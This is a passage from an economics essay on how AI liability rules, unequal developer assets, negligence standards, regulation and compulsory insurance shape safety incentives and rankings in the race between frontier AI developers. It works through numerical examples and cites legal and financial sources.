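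In the contest between two firms, by contrast, an equal charge left the odds at 60 to 40. The results differ because the prize in a contest is fixed, whereas customers buy less when prices rise. Developers face both situations at once, since they compete to build the strongest system and fund that work partly from current sales. A rival that loses sales may therefore also lose some of its chance of leading.

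The charges in the table are very large compared with the cost of production. A charge of 0.1 would raise the leader's share by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If expected liability is a small part of what a developer spends, such charges will hardly affect the market.

### Whether established developers gain

The leader in the example gains market share but loses money. A charge of 3 raises its costs by 3 per unit but the price by only 2, so its profit falls by half. The leader would have no financial reason to ask for such a rule.

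An established developer could benefit from asking for other rules. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, show that a dominant firm can profit from higher costs across an industry if they raise the price it can get for its existing output by more than its own average cost. Its competitors don't have to go out of business, and it doesn't have to sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war. One of their examples is an industry-wide wage agreement that, according to the economist Oliver Williamson, raised costs more for small firms that relied on labour than for dominant firms that relied on capital. Salop and Scheffman add that government regulations can also raise rivals' relative costs.

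Legal bills may work this way even when they are equal. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, find that a firm can gain from an equal increase in fixed costs, which don't depend on sales, if the increase forces a competitor out. They mention regulation and abusive lawsuits as possible causes of such an increase. Suppose the firms in the two-firm example face no charge per unit, but each must spend 5.5 on lawyers to stay in business. The rival was earning 5.4, so it leaves. The leader then has the market to itself and earns 14.75 after paying its lawyers, up from 11.1. It gains from any legal bill between about 5.4 and 9.1. An established developer would thus have reason to oppose liability if it mostly meant damages that grow with sales, but might welcome it if it mostly meant a large legal department.

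The ranking can also change in Hviid and Olczak's model, because the surviving firm may be less efficient than the one it excludes. If the legal bill in the example is 12, the market has room for only one firm. If the firm with a unit cost of 2 is already established and certain to stay, a newcomer with a unit cost of 1 would earn 11.1 before its legal bill and lose money after paying it, so it would stay out. In AI, a start-up with few sales might have a better chance of leading than an older company with many, but a high fixed cost could stop it from trying.

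There is little evidence that AI companies support liability because it favours established developers. Ball noted in 2025 that some of the tech industry was backing negligence bills much broader than SB 1047, but he also finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep competitors out.

### Liability for frontier developers only

Supporters of liability can reply that the rule need not cover small companies. Lawmakers could limit it to frontier developers, which build the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law that Frazier discusses, takes this approach by covering models that require vast computing power or money. Small developers would then have no new duties, but they would remain liable for negligence under ordinary tort law.

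Some of the burden could still reach smaller firms. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, warns in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that rules for the largest models also affect the start-ups that build products on them. For instance, a developer that expects to pay damages may raise its prices or forbid risky uses. Ball adds that the frontier moves quickly, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover more models and eventually smaller firms.

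The exemption also doesn't help weaker developers above the threshold. Both firms in the two-firm market could be frontier developers, and the rival would still lose its share. These weaker frontier developers matter most in the race, because a developer far below the frontier is unlikely to overtake the leader even if it has no legal costs. Making lawsuits cheaper to defend would help a frontier developer with modest sales more than an exemption it doesn't qualify for.

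## The case that equal liability favours developers with little to lose

A developer with modest sales may struggle to pay its lawyers, but it also has less to lose in court. Nobody can collect $20 billion from a company that owns $4 billion. A much richer rival under the same rule has more reason to be careful. Because the poorer company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, it has less to lose by skipping safety work, and doing so might move it up the ranking.

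### How care depends on assets

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In Shavell's model, it distorts decisions about whether to take on a risky activity and how carefully to carry it out. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear power plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility can lose no more than $100 million. It then also has too little reason to run the plant safely. An AI developer faces similar decisions about whether to release a risky model and how much to test it first.

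Shavell proves that under strict liability a person with very few assets takes no care, and that above some level of wealth, care increases with assets. Ramakrishnan's hypothetical developer, which could cause $200 billion in harm, follows this pattern. The table shows which safety programme is cheapest for the developer at different levels of wealth, calculated from his costs and probabilities.

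| Developer's assets | Cheapest choice under strict liability | Chance of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | No programme | 2% |
| $1 billion to $8 billion | Basic | 1% |
| $8 billion to $37.5 billion | Advanced | 0.5% |
| Over $37.5 billion | Comprehensive | 0.1% |

A developer needs more than seven times the $5 billion in Ramakrishnan's example to choose the comprehensive programme, though not the full $200 billion.

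Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a party that takes due care isn't liable. If courts treated the comprehensive programme as due care, the developer would choose it once it had $30 billion, rather than the $37.5 billion needed under strict liability. Below $30 billion, it would make the same choices under either rule.

### When the order changes

In the earlier contest, the leader has an ability of 3 and its rival has an ability of 2. Each unit of skipped safety work costs either firm 1 before any liability. In this example, liability adds an expected cost of 1 per unit for a firm that can pay in full. If both firms can pay in full, each faces a total cost of 2 per unit and skips 12 units. The leader's chance of winning is then 60%, the same as without liability.

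Now suppose the harm is $20 billion. The leader has just enough to pay it, but the rival has only $4 billion. The rival would pay a fifth of the damages, so its cost is 1.2 while the leader's is 2. The leader then skips 12.5 units and the rival skips 20.8, and the leader's chance of winning falls to 47%.

When costs differ, the firm with the lower cost skips proportionately more. With abilities *a*₁ and *a*₂ and costs *k*₁ and *k*₂, the odds of winning become *a*₁/*k*₁ : *a*₂/*k*₂. The leader therefore loses first place when

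*k*₁/*k*₂ > *a*₁/*a*₂.

In the example, the leader's cost is 1.67 times its rival's, but its ability is only 1.5 times as great.

Liability still makes both firms safer, since each would skip 24 units without it. On average, the winner will have skipped about 17 units, but this would be 12 if both firms could pay in full.

The result depends on the size of the harm. In the next table, the leader always has $20 billion and the rival $4 billion. The probability of a harm falls in proportion to its size, so a firm able to pay in full would always have an expected liability of 1 per unit.

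| Size of the harm | Leader's cost | Rival's cost | Leader skips | Rival skips | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 60% |
| $10 billion | 2 | 1.4 | 12.5 | 17.8 | 51% |
| $20 billion | 2 | 1.2 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 47% |
| $100 billion | 1.2 | 1.04 | 20.5 | 23.6 | 57% |

The rival is ahead only for harms between $12 billion and $28 billion. Both firms can pay for a small harm, or at least most of it. Neither can pay for more than a fraction of a very large one, so the original order returns, but liability for harms that large hardly deters anyone.

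Heavier liability makes the reversal worse. If expected liability were 3 per unit instead of 1, a $20 billion harm would give the leader a cost of 4 and the rival a cost of 1.6, and the leader's chance would drop to about 38%. Lawmakers who raised damages to make developers more careful would therefore also increase the advantage of having fewer assets. However, the leader could be the poorer firm. If it had the $4 billion and its rival the $20 billion, liability of 1 per unit would raise the leader's chance from 60% to 71%.

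### Which developers could pay $20 billion

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks which AI developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure because he thinks it is about the most commercial insurance any one company can get. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, though it didn't fund the research.

Trout thought it very likely that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay. Each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. He was much less confident about the start-ups, whose main assets were algorithms, brands and staff. Algorithms may sell for little after a bankruptcy, and staff can leave for a competitor because California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses. He thought having to pay $20 billion could easily bankrupt the start-ups, though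 Anthropic was the most likely exception because it might be able to raise more money.

Trout's figures for Anthropic, which put its value at about $60 billion, are now far out of date. Its shares went on sale to the public in November 2026 at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). Victims can't collect a valuation, which mostly reflects the profits that investors expect in future, but a company can sell new shares to pay its debts if investors are still willing to buy them. At $1.5 trillion, $20 billion is about 1.3% of Anthropic's value. If a catastrophe wiped out nine tenths of that value, it would be about 13%.

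Cash is more useful to victims. Williams's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that at the end of June, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash than Anthropic among companies that aren't banks. At the end of September, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026), a Chinese report on its accounts. It then received about $91.6 billion from the public share sale and $26 billion from a private one, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). That adds up to almost $250 billion, less whatever it has spent since September, so Anthropic can now clearly pay $20 billion.

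However, Anthropic rents much of its computing power, though it also plans to build its own data centres, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investment site Augment, says that Anthropic pays a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, $1.25 billion a month for the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. If xAI owns those chips, victims of a catastrophe it caused might be able to have them sold, but victims of one caused by Anthropic could not, because Anthropic only rents them.

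Anthropic has also made large purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $70 billion of the total falls due within a year, and that some $214 billion belongs to agreements that have termination rights or haven't yet met their starting conditions. Some of the contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the computing power. The company's actual debt is much smaller, at $6.2 billion.

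These commitments matter little to victims while Anthropic can pay everyone. In a bankruptcy, though, suppliers could claim damages for broken contracts. Suppose $100 billion were left, victims were owed $20 billion, and suppliers with an equal right to payment were owed $180 billion. Victims would then receive only half of what they were owed. Lenders with a claim on particular assets would be paid first. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), about $121 billion of the commitments are for Google's cloud services, so one of Anthropic's main competitors could be claiming the same money as its victims.

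xAI has changed even more since Trout wrote. It now belongs to SpaceX, which raised about $75 billion in its own share sale in June 2026 and was worth about $1.9 trillion in November, by Ortutay's account. Trout had considered xAI better able to pay than most start-ups, partly because Musk is so rich. But shareholders don't normally have to pay their company's debts, whether the shareholder is Musk or a parent company. The wealth behind xAI would reach victims only if its owners chose to rescue it, or if the part of SpaceX that owed the damages also held the money. The same protection gives any developer a way to have little to lose, by putting its riskiest work into a separate company with few assets.

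OpenAI is harder to judge because private companies don't have to publish their accounts, and OpenAI doesn't plan to sell shares to the public until 2027. In 2025 Trout thought it probably lacked the cash to pay $20 billion at once but might persuade investors to provide it. He also thought investors might panic and sell, which could force the company into bankruptcy.

Several of the richest American developers therefore have similar exposure to a harm of $20 billion, so the reversal in the two-firm example is unlikely among them. Their exposure could still differ for much larger harms. Suppose a harm causes $1 trillion in damages, which the leader could pay in full while its rival could pay only $250 billion. With abilities of 3 and 2 and the same full expected liability of 1 per unit, their costs would be 2 and 1.25, and the leader's chance of winning would fall to 48%. Even with $250 billion,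 the rival counts as having little to lose because its assets would cover only a quarter of the damages.

The developers least able to pay are small start-ups, such as Imbue, which had a valuation of about $1 billion in 2025. They threaten safety more than they threaten the ranking. With an expected liability of 1 per unit, a leader more than twice as able as its rival stays ahead even if the rival would pay nothing, but the rival could still cause a catastrophe.

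### Why a developer with few assets might be careful

Shavell's model includes only the assets a firm has now. A bankrupt firm also loses the profits it would have made later, because it closes or its creditors take it over. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout describes, argue that the prospect of this loss gives a firm a reason to be careful even when it has few assets.

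Suppose the rival with $4 billion in the contest also expects future profits worth $10 billion today. A $20 billion harm would cost its owners $14 billion, which raises its cost of cutting safety from 1.2 to 1.7. If the leader's cost stays at 2, the leader is ahead again, with a 56% chance of winning. If the rival's future profits were worth $30 billion and it couldn't borrow against them, a $20 billion harm would cost it $34 billion, so it would have reason to be more careful than a firm that could pay the damages.

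This helps only if the firm otherwise expects to survive. Evans and Gilpatric distinguish between the risk of bankruptcy from an accident and the risk of bankruptcy from a failing business. When the second risk is greater, spending on safety brings failure closer, and the firm takes even less care than you would expect from its low assets alone. A developer that will close unless its next model succeeds is in this position, with little cash for testing and few future profits to protect.

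Evans and Gilpatric acknowledge that a firm launching a major new product may either succeed greatly or fail completely, with little in between. Such a firm doesn't always take more care when it has more assets. Many AI start-ups probably fit this description better than a steadily profitable factory does.

Failing firms appear to take less care. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed about 350 American companies that had permits to discharge pollutants into water and later declared bankruptcy. The rate at which they exceeded their permit limits rose by 50% as bankruptcy approached, then returned to its earlier level after they filed. Bellon and Boualam (2024), in *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, similarly find that oil and gas companies pollute more per unit of output as their finances worsen. Both studies concern financial distress, which isn't the same as having few assets.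 A start-up with $4 billion and patient investors may be under less pressure than a much larger company that can't pay next month's bills.

Large developers can also get into financial distress. Ortutay notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division have all lost more money than they have made. Williams warns that if Anthropic's revenue grows too slowly, it could struggle to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. Its cash protects it for now, but such commitments could put a rich developer in distress much faster than a small company could run up similar debts.

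Limited assets can also make care cheaper. Shavell treats care as effort, like a driver's attention, but most AI safety work costs money. The economist Randolph Beard pointed out that if a firm is going to lose everything in an accident, any money it has already spent on safety would otherwise have gone to the victims. If the chance of such an accident is 1%, a dollar of safety work costs the firm's owners 99 cents on average, because in one case out of a hundred they would have lost that dollar anyway. If the chance is 50%, it costs them 50 cents.

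In theory, this discount could make a poor firm too careful. Trout, following Shavell, thinks it matters little for rare catastrophes, which is consistent with the 99-cent figure. The discount also applies only to work that makes an accident less likely, not to work that limits the damage. But it weakens the case for negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, firms that can't pay in full take more care under strict liability than under negligence, the opposite of Shavell's result.

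One possible remedy is to require every developer to hold a minimum amount of assets. Evans and Gilpatric prefer this to compulsory insurance for firms in financial distress. Trout objects that the requirement could add to the distress it is meant to relieve, because a firm that must close if its assets fall below a threshold is closer to closing than it was without the rule. The requirement could also shut out start-ups that never had the required assets.

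### Whether unequal assets are the main problem

Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the main reason AI developers take too little care, which surprised him because he had earlier argued that it was. He thinks other causes matter at least as much. Developers are racing for a market they expect to be enormous. They pay for safety research that partly benefits their competitors, and all of them would suffer if one caused a disaster that turned the public against AI. Their founders may also be overconfident.

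He asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident, and guesses that they wouldn't. His company sells insurance against AI risks, but this conclusion weakens the standard argument for compulsory insurance, which is that companies may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. He still recommends compulsory cover for catastrophes because of the other problems.

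He was also asking where insurers could improve safety the most, which is a different question from the one about ranking. He tested harms only up to the amount insurers might cover, and a developer that could easily pay $20 billion may be unable to pay for a catastrophe ten or fifty times as large.

Large developers might not expect to pay for such a catastrophe in full either. Trout notes that governments can't credibly promise never to rescue an important industry. If the government would save a leading developer but let a small one fail, the leader would risk less than its full assets. That would reduce the small developer's advantage, or even give the advantage to the leader.

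Trout's guess about Altman and Musk is a more serious problem for supporters of equal liability. If the people who run these companies would hardly notice another $80 billion at stake, the prospect of paying damages is unlikely to make them more careful. Differences in assets would also be unlikely to change who leads, but that would be because liability had failed to change anyone's behaviour.

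## Whether liability sets a minimum standard or only a price

Strict liability works like a price, because a developer may take as little care as it likes if it pays for the harm. Even when developers can afford the price and take it seriously, it doesn't set a minimum standard. A parking meter, for example, discourages parking but lets anyone stay who thinks the space is worth the money, while a no-parking zone lets nobody stay. Yet the argument about races depends on developers being able to trust that no rival will fall below some shared level of care.

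### Two firms with different costs of care

The following illustration has two firms, each of which could cause a harm of 100. If a firm takes *x* units of care, the chance of the harm is *e*^(−*x*). A unit of care costs *c*. Under strict liability, a firm that can pay in full chooses *x* to minimize

*c*·*x* + 100·*e*^(−*x*).

It adds care until another unit costs as much as it saves in expected damages, which happens at *x* = ln(100/*c*).

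The low-cost firm pays 1 per unit of care, perhaps because it already has good testing tools, and chooses 4.6 units. The high-cost firm pays 3 per unit and chooses 3.5, so it is three times as likely to cause the harm. Doubling the damages raises each firm's care by 0.7 units, which costs the high-cost firm 2.1 and the low-cost firm 0.7. Both firms become safer, but the high-cost firm still takes 1.1 units less care than its rival, however high the damages go.

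Now suppose a court applies negligence and sets due care at 4. Meeting the standard costs the high-cost firm 12, while falling short would cost it at least 13.5 in care and expected damages. The low-cost firm can meet the standard for 4. Both firms therefore take exactly the minimum care, and the low-cost firm cuts its care from 4.6 to 4 because it has no reason to do more.

| Rule | Low-cost firm's care | High-cost firm's care | Low-cost firm's chance of harm | High-cost firm's chance of harm | Low-cost firm's total cost | High-cost firm's total cost |
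|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, damages of 100 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1% | 3% | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| Strict liability, damages of 200 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| Negligence, due care of 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 4 | 12 |
| Negligence, due care of 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.7% | 3% | 5 | 13.5 |

The last row shows how a negligence standard can fail as a minimum. Meeting a standard of 5 units of care would cost the high-cost firm 15, so it would rather take 3.5 units and pay for any harm. It makes the same choice whenever the standard is above about 4.5. A firm with too few assets to pay in full would stop complying at a lower standard. If the high-cost firm could pay only 50, it would not meet even a standard of 4.

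Negligence can also change the ranking more than strict liability does. Suppose the costs of care are months of delay, and firms treat one month as equivalent to one unit of expected damages. Under strict liability with damages of 100, care delays the low-cost firm by 4.6 months and the high-cost firm by 10.5, a difference of 5.9 months. Under negligence with a due care level of 4, the delays are 4 and 12 months, a difference of 8. A high-cost firm that started seven months ahead would therefore keep its lead under strict liability but lose it under negligence, because strict liability lets the firm save time by taking less care and risking the damages.

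### One standard and two sets of costs

The economist Daniel Spulber similarly argued that, in markets, applying one standard to firms with different costs shifts output between them. For example, suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 10 minus their total output, and each can make a unit for 1. They sell 3 units each. A new safety standard adds 1 to one firm's cost per unit and 3 to its rival's. The firm with the smaller cost increase now sells 3.3 units and its rival sells 1.3, so its share of the market rises from 50% to 71%. Its profit also rises, from 9 to 11.1, even though its costs have gone up.

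When liability raised both firms' costs by the same amount, the leader gained market share but lost money. A developer that can easily meet a uniform standard can profit from it, and so has a reason to lobby for it. *The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards* reports that such standards are widely criticized as inefficient because every firm has to comply whatever the cost.

Strict liability doesn't avoid the problem. In the illustration with two costs of care, the high-cost firm's total cost exceeds its rival's by 7.9 under strict liability with damages of 100, and by 8 under negligence with due care of 4. When firms cause a harm together, the way courts divide the damages also matters. Charreire and Langlais (2017) find that low-cost firms do better when damages are split equally than when they are split by sales. Equal payments therefore widen the gap in market shares.

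### Negligence and strict liability under competition

In the standard economic model, a firm that can pay damages in full takes due care under either strict liability or negligence. In *Tort law under oligopolistic competition*, Mondello and Salies (2016) find that the two rules are no longer equivalent when firms compete, assuming that each firm cares only about average gains and losses (is risk-neutral) and chooses its output in response to the others'. Negligence then leads to the better level of care, but strict liability leads to the same level if firms also need a permit from the authorities.

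Firms' limited capacity may be one reason for the difference. Mondello and Salies (2018), in *The Unilateral Accident Model under a Constrained Cournot-Nash Duopoly*, model two firms that have different capacity limits and choose both production and prevention. In their model, strict liability leads to more output and more risk than negligence does.

An AI developer faces this kind of limit if it needs the same chips for safety checks and for customers. Suppose it has 6 units of computing power, and each unit of service uses 1 unit plus *x* units for checks. Given what its rival sells, its price is 10 minus its own output, and the expected harm from each unit of service is 7.4·*e*^(−*x*). If it could buy unlimited computing power at a price of 1 per unit, it would set *x* at 2 under either strict liability or negligence with due care of 2. With only 6 units, more checking means fewer sales.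 Under strict liability, it lowers *x* to 1.6 and sells 2.3 units of service, for a total expected harm of 3.4. Under negligence, lowering *x* would make it liable for all the harm it caused, so it keeps *x* at 2 and sells 2 units, for a total expected harm of 2.

Mondello and Salies also find that competition lowers safety across the industry under every rule they consider. A stronger firm may have what they call "safety rents" and use them to produce more instead of keeping its safety high. A developer that needs few resources to meet due care would have staff and chips left over, and in a race it might well use them to train its next model.

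These results depend on assumptions about harm. Friehe, Langlais and Schulte (2019) describe Daughety and Reinganum's opposite case, in which harm accumulates with use instead of growing in proportion to sales. A firm subject to negligence would then prefer strict liability. In both cases the firms compete for customers, so neither result establishes what would happen in a race to build the strongest system.

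### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Many legal scholars want stricter rules than negligence for AI. Renee Henson, for example, has defended strict liability for catastrophic harms that AI models cause. Ramakrishnan defends negligence with reservations, partly because developers keep only some of the benefits of their models. Suppose a model that finds flaws in software is worth 100 to the world, of which the developer earns 20. Hackers would also use it, causing expected harm of 30 despite every reasonable precaution. A strictly liable developer would expect to lose 10 by releasing the model, so it would withhold it even though its benefits would far exceed its harm. Under negligence, the developer could release the model without owing damages if courts considered the release reasonable.

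If the expected harm were 150 instead, strict liability would rightly stop the release. Negligence would stop it only if a court found the release itself careless, which Weil doubts would happen. The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on whether it is worse to withhold a useful model or to release a dangerous one. For catastrophic risks, releasing a dangerous model, which is Weil's worry, seems worse.

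Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence can cover almost anything a developer does. Product liability may not apply if a company uses a dangerous model only internally, or if thieves steal it. A shared minimum would have to cover these situations, because developers can save time by neglecting security and internal testing just as they can by rushing a public release.

Existing negligence law protects people against purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer's AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer, the customer generally can't recover the money under that law. There is currently neither a minimum standard nor a price for that kind of harm. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the developer's duty to cover model behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

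He would also let juries infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone, for example when a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide. A more aggressive version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. These changes would help victims who can't afford years of expert evidence, but they would also make negligence more like strict liability. A developer that had taken due care might still have to pay damages because it couldn't convince a jury of that.

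### Adding a standard set by regulators

A regulator can set a minimum more directly, by forbidding developers to operate until they meet it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the choice between regulation and liability depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run. Developers usually know their own models best, which favours liability. The possibility of a catastrophe too large for a developer to pay for, or too hard to trace to one, favours regulation.

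Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows why using both can be better than choosing one. Each party knows how much harm, *h*, it could cause, but the regulator knows only how harms vary across the population. If victims sue with probability *q* and a party has assets *y*, liability leads it to minimize

*x* + *p*(*x*)·*q*·min(*h*, *y*),

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident with care *x*. More dangerous parties take more care, up to the limit of their assets, but everyone takes too little if some victims don't sue. A regulator that can't tell the parties apart must set one standard for all of them. If it relies on regulation alone, it should choose the care that would be right for a party posing the average risk. That is too much for the safer parties and too little for the more dangerous ones.

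Suppose three developers could cause harms of 50, 100 and 300. Each unit of care costs 1, the chance of harm is again *e*^(−*x*), and victims sue only half the time. All three developers can pay in full.

| Policy | Care if harm is 50 | Care if harm is 100 | Care if harm is 300 | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal care | 3.9 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 17.2 |
| Liability alone | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 18.1 |
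| Best single standard | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| Liability and a lower standard | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 17.6 |

With both policies in place, the regulator can lower the minimum standard for all developers from 5.0 to 4.3 units of care, because liability still leads the most dangerous developer to take 5.0. Shavell adds that regulators sometimes know about a danger that the parties underestimate. For instance, a government might know more than AI developers about how terrorists try to obtain weapons.

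Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that Shavell's result depends on courts repeatedly making the same mistake. If victims sue only half the time, courts could award twice the harm. Every developer in the example that could pay the doubled damages would then choose the ideal care, and the standard would be unnecessary. Schmitz finds that when all parties have the same wealth and courts correct damages this way, the best policy is always either liability or regulation alone.

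Using both liability and a standard becomes worthwhile again if developers differ in wealth. A developer with assets of 40 would choose only 3.0 units of care under liability, however large the harm, so it needs a standard. A rich developer can be made to pay full damages, so it may take much more care than the standard requires. Schmitz proves that using both is best when the poor are poor enough and numerous enough, and the rich are rich enough. The standard should again be lower than it would be under regulation alone. In theory, the regulator could do better by setting a standard only for the poor and leaving the rich to liability, but Schmitz notes that this might violate the constitutional right to equal protection. A common minimum avoids that problem, though it constrains some developers more than others.

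There are other ways to combine the two policies. Ramakrishnan cites Matthew Scherer's 2016 proposal that strict liability should ordinarily apply to AI systems that a dedicated agency hasn't certified as safe. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that firms that meet safety standards should sometimes face smaller penalties, or no tort liability, when society gains more from innovation than the innovators do. Complete protection from lawsuits would remove the incentive that liability gives firms to exceed the standard, so the minimum could again become the usual level of safety.

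### What courts would need to know

Regulation that developers must satisfy before they may operate comes closest to a minimum. Among the liability rules, negligence comes closest, as long as every developer would rather meet the standard than pay damages. (An insurer could also enforce a minimum by refusing to cover developers that fall below it.)

A court would need much more information to set such a standard than to apply strict liability, under which it mainly has to establish whether the developer caused the harm and how large the harm was. In the example with two costs of care, a court could work out that the standard must stay below 4.5 only if it knew the high-cost firm's cost of care, how much each unit of care reduces the risk, and the size of the possible harm. It would also have to find out how much care a developer had taken. With this information, a court could instead require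 4.6 units from the low-cost firm and 3.5 from the high-cost firm, which would minimize the total cost to society. But the firms choose these same levels under strict liability, so there would again be no common minimum.

Developers also need to know the standard in advance. If they can't tell whether a court will require three units of care or five, each extra unit only lowers their chance of losing the case, so they have to weigh the cost of care against expected damages, much as they would under strict liability.

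Courts often look to industry practice, but competing developers may all be neglecting the same precautions. A court can decide that the whole industry is careless, though it would then need evidence of what better safety work costs and achieves. California and New York already require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, which should provide some of this evidence. Developers would have to supply much of the rest. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages them from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. He therefore wants government institutions or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce these risks before anyone is harmed.

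## Whether insurance makes developers equally exposed

A developer with $4 billion can't pay for a $20 billion harm, but it may be able to pay an insurer every year to cover the rest. Supporters of compulsory insurance hope this would give poor developers the same reason to be careful as rich ones. Insurance can do this only if the insurer can tell how dangerous each developer is and charges accordingly. As of late 2026, many insurers prefer not to cover AI.

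### From a judgment to a yearly bill

Suppose this developer has a 1% chance each year of causing the $20 billion harm. Without insurance, its expected liability is $40 million a year, because it can lose only its own $4 billion. If it skips some testing and the chance doubles, its expected liability rises by another $40 million. Other people bear the remaining $160 million of added risk.

If the law made the developer buy a policy that would pay the other $16 billion, a premium that only covered expected claims would be $160 million a year. If the developer skipped the testing and the insurer noticed, the premium would double to $320 million. The developer's own expected loss would still rise by $40 million, so skipping the testing would cost it $200 million a year in total, the same as it would cost a developer that could pay the whole judgment. Most of that would be due now, as a higher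 premium, which Trout thinks is useful because AI companies have reasons to play down disasters that may never happen.

The insurance has to be compulsory because a developer that can't lose more than $4 billion has little reason to spend $160 million a year protecting strangers. It also depends on liability. If courts seldom held developers liable, an insurer would expect few claims and could charge even a very careless developer little. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) object to relying on insurance alone for this reason.

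### When premiums are flat or cover is small

In the earlier contest between a leader with $20 billion and a less able rival with $4 billion, whether insurance makes the two firms equally exposed depends heavily on the terms of the policy. Either firm could cause a $20 billion harm. Skipping a unit of safety work costs a firm 2 if it bears the harm in full and 1 if it bears none of it.

| Insurance | Leader's cost | Rival's cost | Leader skips | Rival skips | Leader's chance of winning |
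|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.2 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 47% |
| Rival buys $16 billion of cover, premium follows risk | 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 60% |
| Rival buys $16 billion of cover, flat premium | 2 | 1.2 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 47% |
| Both buy $20 billion of cover, flat premium | 1 | 1 | 24 | 24 | 60% |
| Rival buys $2 billion of cover, premium follows risk | 2 | 1.3 | 12.5 | 19.2 | 49% |

A flat premium doesn't depend on how careful the firm is, so it gives the rival no new reason to do safety work. If both firms insure the whole harm at a flat premium, the leader gets its 60% chance back, but both firms skip as much safety work as they would with no liability. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting clients, charging riskier ones more and making them pay part of each claim.

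With a low limit, such as $2 billion of cover, the rival still bears less than a third of the harm and stays slightly ahead. Some harms would far exceed any policy's limit. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) gives an estimate of $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States, 800 times the $20 billion in the example.

A developer can also insure itself through a captive, a subsidiary that covers its parent company. A captive that insures only its parent and keeps the risk leaves the parent as exposed as before. If the rival moved $2 billion into such a captive, it would have a policy to show the regulator, but victims could still collect only $4 billion in all. If the captive buys cover from other insurers, some of the risk moves to them.

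New developers would have trouble getting affordable coverage even from good insurers. Trout finds that insurers usually charge high premiums for unfamiliar risks, and they have little else on which to judge a company without a record. A 10% premium on a $2 billion policy would be $200 million a year, which is 5% of the rival's assets and 1% of the leader's. If no insurer would cover the rival at any price, an insurance mandate would force it to close.

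### The market in late 2026

Many business policies don't mention AI, so it is unclear whether they cover the harm it causes. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this could lead to disputed claims. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, which gives insurers a reason to exclude AI explicitly.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank paper from September 2026, reports that more than 60 insurers asked state regulators this year for permission to exclude AI. The news site The Information reported in April that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation alone might be enough to lose cover. However, insurers that get permission may not use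 it. AIG, for example, obtained the option and said it had no current plans to exercise it.

These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. They could still matter to developers, because someone hurt by an uninsured business has more reason to sue the company that built the model.

The developers themselves have little insurance for their size. CSIS cites a Financial Times report from October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Insurance didn't fully cover the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The IPO filing also warns that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Microsoft, Meta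 and Google already use captives for some of the risks of running online services.

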